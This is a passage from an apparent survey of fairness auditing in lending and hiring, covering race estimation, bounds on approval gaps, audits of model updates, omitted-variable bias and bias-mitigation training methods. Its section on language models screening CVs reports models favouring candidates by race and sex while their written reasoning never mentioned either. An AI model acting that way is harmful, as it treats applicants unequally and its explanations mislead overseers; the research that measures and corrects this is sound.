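Recent work mainly addresses names missing from the census table. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) represents names as lists of numbers and uses them to estimate the racial composition of the missing surnames. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table with lists of names that a language model generates for each group. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina, its method was about as accurate and well calibrated as standard BISG. (An estimate is well calibrated if, among people who receive a probability of 0.63, about 63% belong to the group.) Adding first names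 improved the results. In estimates of the Democratic share of each race's voters by county, the method did better than BISG for Hispanic voters in Florida but worse for those in North Carolina.

*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) describes other attempts to relax the independence assumption or to adjust the estimates to match known totals. That study of Los Angeles still uses BISG because California does not ask voters for their race. The newer methods extend BISG and improve it slightly, but none of these results suggests that an auditor can treat an estimated race as a recorded one.

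### How estimation errors distort a gap

An auditor with a probability of 0.63 can use it in two ways. Thresholding turns it into a label: with a threshold of 0.5 the applicant counts fully as a member of B, and with a threshold of 0.8 the auditor drops the applicant from the analysis. Weighting keeps the probability, so the applicant counts as 0.63 of a person in B and 0.37 of a person in A. If pᵢ(g) is the estimated probability that applicant i belongs to group g, and Ŷᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the weighted approval rate is

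approval rate(g) = Σ pᵢ(g) Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ(g)

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how each approach goes wrong. Suppose a richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows these proportions and each applicant's address, but not anyone's group. The table gives the gap in approval rates in percentage points, which is positive when A's rate is higher. The top two cases come from Chen and colleagues, and the bottom row swaps the groups' approval rates in the case above it.

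| How the lender decides | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting | Gaps consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 only |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the richer neighbourhood, 30% of A and 20% of B in the poorer | 30 | 54 | 22 | −6 to 86 |

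Thresholding labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B, so the auditor reports the gap between neighbourhoods as the gap between groups. This overstates the group gap in all three cases.

Weighting gives the correct gap when neighbours have the same chance of approval regardless of group. It overstates the gap when the lender favours B among neighbours, and understates it when the lender favours A. The understatement is a problem because an auditor would most want to detect a lender that prefers A among otherwise similar neighbours.

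The problem would not arise with an attribute-blind model if the auditor estimated group membership from every input the model uses, because applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their group. But BISG uses only name and address, and neighbours in A and B may still differ in income or debt.

Chen and colleagues checked both approaches against about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had stated their race. They had no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and generally worsened the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues caution that the better result at 0.5 came from two errors that happened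 to offset each other, so results might differ on another dataset.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics argued that the method overstated disparities.

Using estimated race can also make disparities look smaller than they are. To test explanations, auditors often use a regression to estimate the difference between groups while holding income and other variables fixed. If the auditor enters estimated race as a category, each coefficient mixes the true effects for the groups whose members share that label. According to *STRATA*'s summary of the result, measured disparities can then shrink towards the majority's outcome even when most people are labelled correctly. This probably differs from Chen and colleagues' finding because a regression can remove much of the difference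 between rich and poor neighbourhoods, which inflated the simple gap.

### Reporting a range instead of a figure

The last column of the table follows from the work of Kallus and colleagues, who ask which gaps are possible when decisions sit in one dataset and group membership in another. Take a neighbourhood with n applicants, of whom n_B belong to B, and suppose the lender approves k of them. The number of approved applicants in B must then lie between

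max(0, n_B + k − n) and min(n_B, k)

In the middle case of the table, the richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from A and 30 from B, and the lender approves 73 of the 100. At least 3 of those approved must belong to B, because A has only 70 applicants there, and as many as 30 could. In the poorer neighbourhood, anywhere from 0 to all 27 of the approved applicants could belong to B. B's overall approval rate is therefore between 3% and 57%. Since the lender made 100 approvals in all, A's rate is between 97% and 43%, and the gap can be anything from 94 points in favour of A to 14 points in favour of B.

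The range is a single value in the top row, where address completely determines the decision. It would also be a single value if address completely determined race. Otherwise, adding more records of the same kind will not narrow the range, because they don't link each applicant's decision to their group.

Kallus and colleagues computed such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, estimating race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, which they knew because applicants had stated their race. But every range also contained zero, so an auditor could not have told from these data which group the lenders approved more often. Adding income to county barely helped. The data again lacked surnames, so this did not test BISG itself, which should give narrower ranges.

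Ranges can still give a clear answer when the proxies are strong. Kallus and colleagues also studied a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Genetic markers predict both a patient's ancestry and the right dose, and the ranges showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

It seems sensible for a lender with BISG estimates to report the weighted gap alongside this range and to avoid thresholding. A better remedy is a sample of applicants for whom the lender has both the decision and a self-reported group. The lender can then measure the gap directly, though the result is subject to sampling error and depends on who chooses to answer.

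### What to disclose when labels are missing

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examines audits that compare several models and recommend one. Using four prediction tasks from a US census survey, Tomar compared an ordinary model with four methods meant to reduce disparities. Tomar then hid some or all of the group labels and counted how often the recommendation changed.

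With some labels missing, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%, so the first figure reflects ordinary instability rather than the missing labels. With no labels at all the rate rose to 60.2%, though much of this was an artefact. Two of the methods need labels and, without them, reproduce the ordinary model exactly, so the audit was counting switches between identical models. Treating those models as one brought the rate down to 43.7%.

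Each rerun in the comparison also drew different records, so the variation between reruns reflects the choice of records as well as the randomness of the fitting procedure. A more important limit is that Tomar hid labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models and used the complete labels to evaluate the models. The results therefore concern the stability of a recommendation. They do not show that an auditor can measure a gap accurately when labels are missing, and the example of applicants who leave the question blank suggests otherwise.

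Tomar proposes that an audit disclose nine things. The first three are the models the auditor compared, the rule used to choose among them, and which of them made identical predictions. The next three help readers judge whether a difference is meaningful. They are the variation between reruns with complete labels, the number of people whose group is unknown, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. The last three are the gaps for combinations of attributes, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and which group that is and how often it changes between reruns. New York City already requires hiring audits to report the number of people in unknown categories.

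The last few items are for checking whether an apparent success is misleading. When a method narrowed the race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, some measure for combined groups, such as Black women, got worse in 69.9% of cases. The comparison with reruns matters here too, because two ordinary models that differed only in their seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time.

The disclosures about competing candidates don't apply when the lender audits a single model. The lender still needs to report how many labels are unknown, how they are distributed between groups, and the results for combined groups.

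### When the model changes after the audit

An audit applies to one version of a model. If the lender refits its model on newer applications, the new version may predict default equally well and approve the same 56.4% of applicants, but have an impact ratio of 0.60. It is safest to repeat the audit for every version.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor can identify in advance which replacement models would leave the gap in selection rates unchanged. Yan and Zhang had earlier accepted an update only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases, but that set has to be so large that the owner can hardly change the model. Ajarra and Basu require only that the gap stay the same. The owner states what class of models the replacement will come from, such as decision trees of a certain size, and the auditor looks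 for members of that class whose gap matches the audited model's.

If the class contains M models, the number of cases that suffices to find one match grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × log(8M/δ)

where ε is the error that the auditor will tolerate in the gap and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of cases. Widening the class is much cheaper: with δ at 5%, going from a thousand candidate models to a million raises the number by a little under 60%. In tests on two public datasets, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 cases, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other.

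They also prove that no such audit can work for some classes of models. If a class is flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of answers on sets of cases of any size, no finite sample is enough. A replacement could match the old model's gap on every case the auditor checks and behave quite differently on everyone else. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them, but it is a reason to distrust claims that an audit will cover whatever very flexible model the owner adopts next. Passing the audit also doesn't show that a replacement is fair, since one that keeps the lender's ratio at 0.70 passes.

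### When the owner games the audit

Outside auditors often cannot inspect a model, so they have to send it test cases. The simplest approach is to draw cases from each group, ask for the model's decisions, and compare the average decision for each group. This works only if the model's owner answers honestly. An owner who recognises the audit can give false answers that make the groups look more alike.

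In their work on bias probes, Ajarra and Basu consider an owner who watches how the audit is going and falsifies answers when a disparity starts to emerge. To defend against this, the auditor submits many similar pairs of applicants, each with one from A and one from B, and takes the most common answer. Occasional false answers then don't change the result, provided that similar pairs do get similar decisions.

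The number of repetitions needed rises steeply as owners falsify more answers. If β is the chance that a single answer misleads, either because the owner falsified it or because the similar pair really does get a different result, the number of repetitions grows with 1/(1 − 2β)². Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies it by 16. At β = 0.5 the method fails, because misleading answers are then as common as accurate ones.

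In one experiment, the model's owner falsified answers with a probability of up to 0.40. The auditor's error in estimating the gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the owner concealed the disparity in none of the five runs. Another method, which first reconstructs the whole model from its answers, was perfectly accurate with an honest owner. The method's error rose to 0.074 when the owner falsified answers, and the owner concealed the disparity in 20% of runs.

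Repetition does not help against an owner who lies most of the time, or who answers the auditor with one model and uses another on real applicants. The encrypted protocol of Kilbertus and colleagues uses a digital fingerprint to guard against this switch. A simpler safeguard is to audit the decisions that the lender sent to applicants. The lender could withhold some of these records, but each applicant has a copy of the decision, so an auditor can contact a random sample of applicants and compare their copies with the lender's records.

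## Training a model without the attribute

The lender's model had an impact ratio of 0.70 even though it took no group label as an input. Firms often leave the label out because they believe a model cannot discriminate by a trait it never receives. According to MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card by saying it did not consider gender when assessing creditworthiness.

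Proxies such as occupation and marital status stay in the data after the analyst deletes the protected attribute. In one set of consumer loans, researchers could predict an applicant's gender from the other variables with up to 91% accuracy, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Fitting chooses the weights that best predict repayment. If group membership helps predict repayment, removing the attribute shifts the weights on its proxies, even if the model never predicts anyone's gender.

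### How the weights shift

Suppose that the score that best reflects an applicant's chance of repaying is

true score = 2x − G

where x is 1 for applicants with savings and 0 for those without, and G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A. At the same level of savings, someone in B scores one point lower. Suppose also that savings and group are related, so that a regression of G on x has a slope of 0.5:

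G = a + 0.5x + u

Here u is the part of G that savings do not predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives

true score = 2x − (a + 0.5x + u) = −a + 1.5x − u

An analyst without G can only fit −a + 1.5x, so the coefficient on savings falls from 2 to 1.5. Having savings is still worth two points to any individual, but it also makes membership of B more likely, and the blind model's coefficient combines the two effects. The general rule is

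blind coefficient = effect of x + (effect of G × slope of G on x) = 2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.5

Statisticians call the difference omitted-variable bias. An analyst can avoid it by including G when fitting the formula and then averaging over G when scoring applicants.

To see whom the omission helps, let B make up 20% of applicants without savings and 70% of those with savings, so that a is 0.2:

| Applicant | True score | Blind score | Error |
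|---|---|---|---|
| A, no savings | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B, no savings | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| A, savings | 2 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| B, savings | 1 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

The blind model overrates everyone in B and underrates everyone in A. Its scores are right on average at each level of savings, but the smaller group at each level has the larger error, because the blind score is closer to the larger group's true score. The effect on approvals depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 1.2, a model with G would approve only members of A with savings, while the blind model approves everyone with savings.

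If members of B were instead better risks at the same level of savings, the true score would be 2x + G. The blind coefficient would rise to 2.5, every error would change sign, and the blind model would underrate B. Removing the proxy would not correct these errors. If savings were unrelated to group, the coefficient on savings would stay at 2, but the blind model would still give both groups the same average adjustment.

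### When women are the better credit risks

In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) observed this shift when they fitted a standard credit-scoring model, with and without gender, to about 79,000 car loans from a bank in the European Union. Women made up just over a quarter of the borrowers, and with the other variables held fixed, their odds of default were about 37% lower than men's. Dropping gender made the model score a typically female occupation more favorably (the coefficient on default moved from −0.51 to −0.61) and a typically male one slightly less favorably.

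Removing gender hardly changed accuracy. On loans set aside for testing, both models had an 89% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. But the models differed in whom they approved. Andreeva and Matuszyk compared unmarried applicants, since husbands often apply on behalf of married women, and set the cut-off to reject 60% of them. The model with gender rejected 45% of women and 71% of men, while the model without it rejected 54% of women and 65% of men.

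Leaving gender out therefore made women worse off but made approval rates more equal. The ratio of men's approval rate to women's rose from 53% to 76%. Judged by impact ratio, the blind model is better, even though it rejected women who were better risks than some of the men it approved.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, asked how much the law itself contributes to this problem. They took public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, and simulated three legal regimes for loans other than mortgages:

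1. The lender may collect gender and use it in the model, as in Singapore.
2. The lender may collect gender but may not use it as an input to individual lending decisions, as in the European Union.
3. The lender may neither collect nor use it, as in the United States.

Keeping gender out of the models increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%, INSEAD Knowledge reports. In one of the simulations, allowing the models to use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*. In the car-loan study, women's gains meant fewer approvals for men because Andreeva and Matuszyk held total approvals fixed. The lender in the Home Credit simulation could approve more people overall, which would also explain why its profit rose.

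The researchers measured discrimination by comparing positive predictive values, the share of approved applicants of each gender who are good borrowers. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. But Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that default rates can differ between groups of approved borrowers even if the lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and applies one cut-off, because one group may include more very safe applicants. The figure of 2.8 is also a multiple, so it does not show the gap between women and men in percentage points. The change in rejection rates is easier to interpret.

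INSEAD Knowledge illustrates the mechanism with an example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five, and both deserve a loan, but a man with three years does not. About 80% of past borrowers are men. A model blind to gender has to treat all applicants with three years of experience alike, and it rejects them all because it learned mostly from men. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley gives the same two conditions for this result, that women are more creditworthy in these data and that they are a minority.

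Omitted-variable bias accounts for the discrimination in the study's simpler statistical models. The researchers attribute the discrimination in the machine-learning models to changes in how the training procedure builds and selects variables. Some variables predict default well only in combination with gender, so the procedure also drops them when gender is excluded. The machine-learning models were still less discriminatory, more accurate and more profitable than the statistical ones.

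### When leaving the attribute out helps a disadvantaged group

A single blind model can favour one protected group and disfavour another. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by an online US lender whose model used neither race nor gender. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from each group, so an unusually low return suggests that a group paid too little for its risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women.

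The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers fitted their own model, blind to race and gender, to the same inputs. This model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. The change would also have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised it by 1.5 points for women. As with the car loans, overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the attributes.

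These results depend on a reconstructed model and on race and gender estimated from names. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's own model made the same errors. In terms of the equation, being Black entered the score like −G and being a woman like +G.

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) makes the most direct case for leaving the protected attribute out of a model. Höltgen and Oliver compared models trained with and without one on two US census datasets and a dataset of Swiss job seekers. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship reduced the gap between groups' selection rates by about 15 to 80%. Accuracy never fell by more than 1% and sometimes rose.

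Their simplest example is a model that predicts from education and sex whether a New Yorker earns at least $50,000. It predicted a high income for men with at least a two-year associate's degree, but only for women with at least a master's degree. When sex was left out, the model predicted a high income for everyone with at least a bachelor's degree. The share of women predicted to have a high income rose from 21% to 45%, the share of men fell from 48% to 39%, and accuracy went from 70.0% to 69.9%.

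The form of the model contributes to this. A logistic regression, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, subtracts the same amount from every woman's score before converting the score into a probability. A deduction that lowers a probability from 95% to 90% lowers another from 68% to 50%. The deduction therefore changes probabilities most near a 50% cut-off, where it can reverse decisions. Outcomes are also hardest to predict for people near this cut-off, so reversing their decisions reduces accuracy only slightly.

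Höltgen and Oliver apply the argument to an algorithm that Austria's employment service developed to decide who gets job training. The algorithm sorts job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment and offers the expensive programmes only to those at medium risk. The published model deducted points for being a woman, and it put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which gets no training. Defenders said the model reflected real chances on the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from the Swiss records. When their decision-tree model used gender, it put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group. Without gender, it put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men in that group and ranked people by risk almost as well.

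### Why the studies disagree

The results look contradictory, but in each of them the effect on a group follows from how its recorded outcomes compare with those of otherwise similar people:

| Study | Group | Recorded outcomes, other inputs equal | Effect of leaving the attribute out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreeva and Matuszyk | Women seeking car loans | Fewer defaults | More rejections |
| Kelley and colleagues | Women seeking consumer loans | Fewer defaults | More rejections |
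| Coots and colleagues | Women seeking personal loans | Fewer defaults | Fewer approvals |
| Coots and colleagues | Black applicants for personal loans | More defaults | More approvals |
| Höltgen and Oliver | Women in the income example | Fewer high incomes | More selected |

The studies also use different measures. Kelley and colleagues compare how often approved women and men repay, while Höltgen and Oliver compare how often the model selects women and men. The blind car-loan model harmed women, but it would count as an improvement by the second measure because it narrowed the gap in approval rates from 26 points to 11.

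The studies agree much more on accuracy, which usually falls very little when the attribute is left out. This should hold when the other inputs already carry most of the relevant information, or when many people are close to the cut-off. It is less likely to hold when the attribute adds a lot of information that the other inputs lack. Höltgen and Oliver mention medicine as a field where using the attribute may do more good than harm, and they recommend trying models with and without it. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) also reports that a blind model did better than explicit fairness adjustments, but it used synthetic data, in which the proxies may have been weaker than in real lending.

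The choice of outcome also matters. Repayment is a fairly direct measure of what a lender wants to know. Income and employment depend partly on how employers have treated people, so a model that accurately predicts lower pay for women may still be a poor guide to whom an employer should hire. When a group's recorded outcomes are worse because of past discrimination, a model trained without the attribute passes on less of that discrimination than one trained with it, but it still passes some on through the other variables.

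### Controlling inputs or testing outcomes

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that lending law should stop relying on restrictions on inputs. Gillis contends that deleting race from a machine-learning model creates a "myth of colorblindness", since the deletion cannot guarantee that the model's prices don't discriminate. Regulators could exclude more variables, but the model would then predict less accurately. Gillis warns that this could preserve existing inequality, because better predictions might help lenders find creditworthy people whom they now turn away. In Andreeva and Matuszyk's data, accuracy did fall significantly when they removed both gender and the variables associated with it.

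Gillis also notes that ordinary credit variables have never been neutral. Some reflect existing disadvantage, such as income when employers underpay women, and others measure a borrower inaccurately. Deleting race or sex corrects neither problem. Gillis proposes that regulators test a model's outcomes instead, so that they can weigh unequal prices against wider access to credit. She illustrates the argument with a hypothetical lender that prices loans for real mortgage applicants in a Boston dataset. The dataset has no repayment records, so she simulated defaults from the pattern of rejected applications and scaled them to match published default rates. The simulation can show how such a model behaves, but not how large the effect would be at a real lender.

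Outcome tests do not guarantee what blindness does, which is that a man and a woman whose other details match get the same score. Höltgen and Oliver's income model that uses sex openly breaks this rule by requiring a master's degree of women and an associate's degree of men. That would be hard to defend to a woman with a bachelor's degree, even if it made the model slightly more accurate.

Blindness is also easy to verify. An inspector can read the list of inputs, or change an applicant's recorded sex and confirm that the score stays the same. Unlike an outcome test, this inspection needs no group labels for real applicants, no large sample and no agreement on which gap to measure. But it would not catch an analyst who added first names as an input to penalise women. New York's investigators therefore compared outcomes as well, rather than relying only on Goldman's statement about gender.

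The guarantee also weakens as the number of inputs grows. With a scorecard of ten items, many men and women have the same details and so receive the same score. With hundreds of variables that together identify gender nine times out of ten, few men and women match on everything, so a promise to treat matching applicants alike protects hardly anyone. Gillis's objection is therefore much stronger against a lender with a very large dataset than against one with a short scorecard, though neither kind of check replaces the other.

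### Language models that read CVs

An employer can't remove a protected attribute from a CV by deleting a column. Even without the name and pronouns, the CV may mention a women's chess club, maternity leave or a historically Black college. Amazon once trained a hiring model on the records of its employees, who were mostly men. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the model still discriminated against women after Amazon removed names and gender, and that Amazon discovered this before using the model on real applicants because it had gender data to test with.

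Employers now use large language models to screen CVs and can instruct the model to ignore race and sex. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether the instructions still work when the task looks more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks took real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

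With a simple prompt, the candidates' race and sex made almost no difference to interview rates. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and of women over men. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed this bias, as did models that anyone can download. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture did not remove the bias.

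Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and the model never mentioned race or sex in its written reasoning. An employer who reads a model's explanations could therefore miss a bias that would show up in a comparison of interview rates.

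The researchers also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models they tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to blind the downloadable models from the inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as race often corresponds to a particular direction in them. The method has four steps:

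1. Give the model invented descriptions of people that differ by race, and average each layer's activations for the Black and the white versions.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction u of length one.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model reads a CV, move its activations v along u to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

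The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 1 along the direction, b is 2, and the edit moves every candidate to 2. The researchers do the same for sex. Candidates then no longer differ along either direction, though the activations may still contain information about race or sex in other forms.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one. It also reduced the preference for candidates from Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented people. This is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a broad test of knowledge.

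Finding the directions requires group labels only for the invented people, so the employer never needs to know a real candidate's race. The method is therefore closest to using the attribute at training time. It differs from deleting a column because it acts on what the model has inferred from the whole CV.

The experiment covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions, and used models that newer ones have since replaced. It also compared identical CVs, so it tested whether a model treats matching candidates alike. Real applicants differ in experience and education, so an employer whose model passed this test perfectly could still have an impact ratio of 0.70. Making the edit also requires access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models do not normally give customers.

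## Using the attribute in training or in scoring

A lender that wants to raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.80, while still approving 60% of applicants in group A, has to approve 48% of those in group B. That is 960 people instead of 840. If it can't make more loans in total, it has to shift approvals between the groups, and reaches 0.80 with 4,700 approvals in A and 940 in B. Either way, it needs some method of choosing who in B gets the additional loans. The main methods all use group labels, but at different times:

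| Method | What it uses | When | Does scoring require the applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Groups and outcomes of past applicants | Before fitting | No |
| Constrained training | Groups, outcomes and other details of past applicants | In every round of fitting | No |
| Adversarial training | The same | Throughout fitting | No |
| Averaging out the attribute | Group as an ordinary input | In fitting; a constant replaces it afterwards | No |
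| Group-specific cut-offs | Each new applicant's score and group | After fitting, for every decision | Yes |

### Using the attribute only in training

Reweighing changes the training data and leaves the fitting procedure alone. Kamiran and Calders described it in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). Each past applicant counts for more or less in the fitting, according to the weight

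w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have group g and outcome y if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the lender knew the outcomes of all 10,000 applicants, and 6,000 of the 8,000 people in A (75%) and 1,200 of the 2,000 in B (60%) repaid. Overall 72% repaid, so a repayer in B gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.72 ÷ 0.12 = 1.2. Defaulters in B get 0.7, repayers in A 0.96 and defaulters in A 1.12. With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 72%.

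The analyst can then use any model-fitting program that accepts weights. But reweighing equalises the recorded outcomes, not the model's approvals, so a gap in approvals will remain if applicants in B have lower incomes and the model relies on income. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, report a similar result for hiring. They repeated the records of high-performing minority workers until the racial groups in the training data matched. This reduced the difference in the model's scores between groups only slightly, and made the model slightly less accurate.

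Constrained training sets a limit on the gap and looks for the most accurate model within it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with ordinary fitting programs. For two groups and a limit ε on the gap in selection rates, the objective is

minimise over h, maximise over λ ≥ 0: error(h) + λ × [P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) − P(h(X) = 1 | G = B) − ε]

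where h is a candidate model, error(h) is the share of applicants it misclassifies, and λ is the price of exceeding the limit. To get from approval rates of 60% and 42% to 60% and 48%, the lender would set ε at 0.12. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the price. If the current model's gap is above 0.12, λ goes up. If it is below, λ goes down.
2. Refit with new costs. The program turns λ into a cost on each training record. Since A makes up 80% of applicants and B 20%, approving someone in A costs an extra λ ÷ 0.8, or 1.25λ, and approving someone in B costs λ ÷ 0.2, or 5λ, less. An ordinary program that can handle unequal costs then fits the next model.

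*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) presents this as one example of a wider technique, which uses existing tools for one learning problem to solve another. The method works with any type of model and with many definitions of fairness, but only one definition at a time. Its main version produces a mixture of models from successive rounds, and the firm draws one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants can then get different decisions, which a lender would struggle to explain to the one it rejected. A simpler version tries a grid of values for λ and returns a single model.

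Adversarial training, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), fits two models at once. The predictor estimates the outcome, while the adversary tries to guess each person's group from the predictor's output. In simplified form, the predictor minimises

error in predicting the outcome − α × adversary's error in guessing the group

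so it gains when the adversary guesses badly. A higher α puts more weight on hiding the group. The analyst discards the adversary after training.

Adversarial training depends on a strong adversary, because a predictor can defeat a weak one while its output still carries plenty of information about the group. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, note that this training is often unstable in language models, and that a newly trained model can generally still detect the private attribute afterwards. They got better results by training several adversaries and forcing each to rely on different signals.

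### Averaging out the attribute

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) presents a method for removing the omitted-variable bias of an attribute-blind model, rather than targeting any particular gap. The analyst fits the model with the attribute as an ordinary input, then gives everyone the attribute's average value when scoring.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) uses an invented example in which a model predicts which of 50 Black and 50 white defendants will miss a court date. In the example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record.

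| Model | Weight on a criminal record | Average predicted risk, Black defendants | Average predicted risk, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | 54.1 points | 80% | 20% |
| Race left out | 70.7 points | 67% | 32% |
| Race averaged out | 54.1 points | 64% | 37% |

When race is an input, being Black adds 33.0 percentage points to the predicted risk. Leaving race out removes that penalty but adds 16.7 points to the weight on a criminal record, which then partly acts as a proxy for race. Averaging the predictions over race keeps the weight on a record at 54.1 points and adds 16.5 points to everyone's risk, because half the defendants are Black. Two people with the same record then get the same score. The remaining 27-point gap between racial groups comes entirely from differences in their records. The method does not correct for these differences, even if biased policing produced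 some of the records.

Yang and Dobbie also propose a variant that fits the model to white defendants only and applies it to everyone. In data from New York City's pretrial system, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

Averaging out can also work against a disadvantaged group. In Andreeva and Matuszyk's study of car loans, the blind model scored applicants higher for having a typically female occupation. Averaging gender out would remove that advantage, so women would probably get fewer approvals than under the blind model. The lender with a ratio of 0.70 therefore can't assume that this method will move its ratio closer to 0.80.

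### Separate cut-offs for each group

With the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues, the lender reaches 960 approvals by lowering the cut-off for the 2,000 applicants in B until 120 more qualify. These are the highest-scoring people in B whom it had rejected. Nobody in A loses a loan unless the lender must also keep total approvals constant.

The lender needs to know the group of every new applicant. If it estimates the group, it may apply the wrong cut-off, since an applicant with a BISG probability of 0.63 for B may belong to A. More seriously, two people with the same score can openly get different decisions because of their group. US law generally treats that as disparate treatment, and a statute forbids cut-offs that differ by race or sex in employment tests.

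### Who gains when the final model has no group label

Lipton and colleagues argue that training-time methods often bring back unequal treatment in a less accurate and more arbitrary form, even though they seem to avoid it by giving people with the same details the same decision.

Constrained training shows why. Suppose λ has settled at 0.04, and that a wrong approval and a wrong rejection each add 1 to the loss. Without a limit on the gap, the model would approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. With the limit, approving someone in B adds 0.20 less to the loss, and approving someone in A adds 0.05 more. A lender that applied these adjustments openly would approve applicants in B with at least a 40% chance of repaying, and applicants in A with at least a 52.5% chance.

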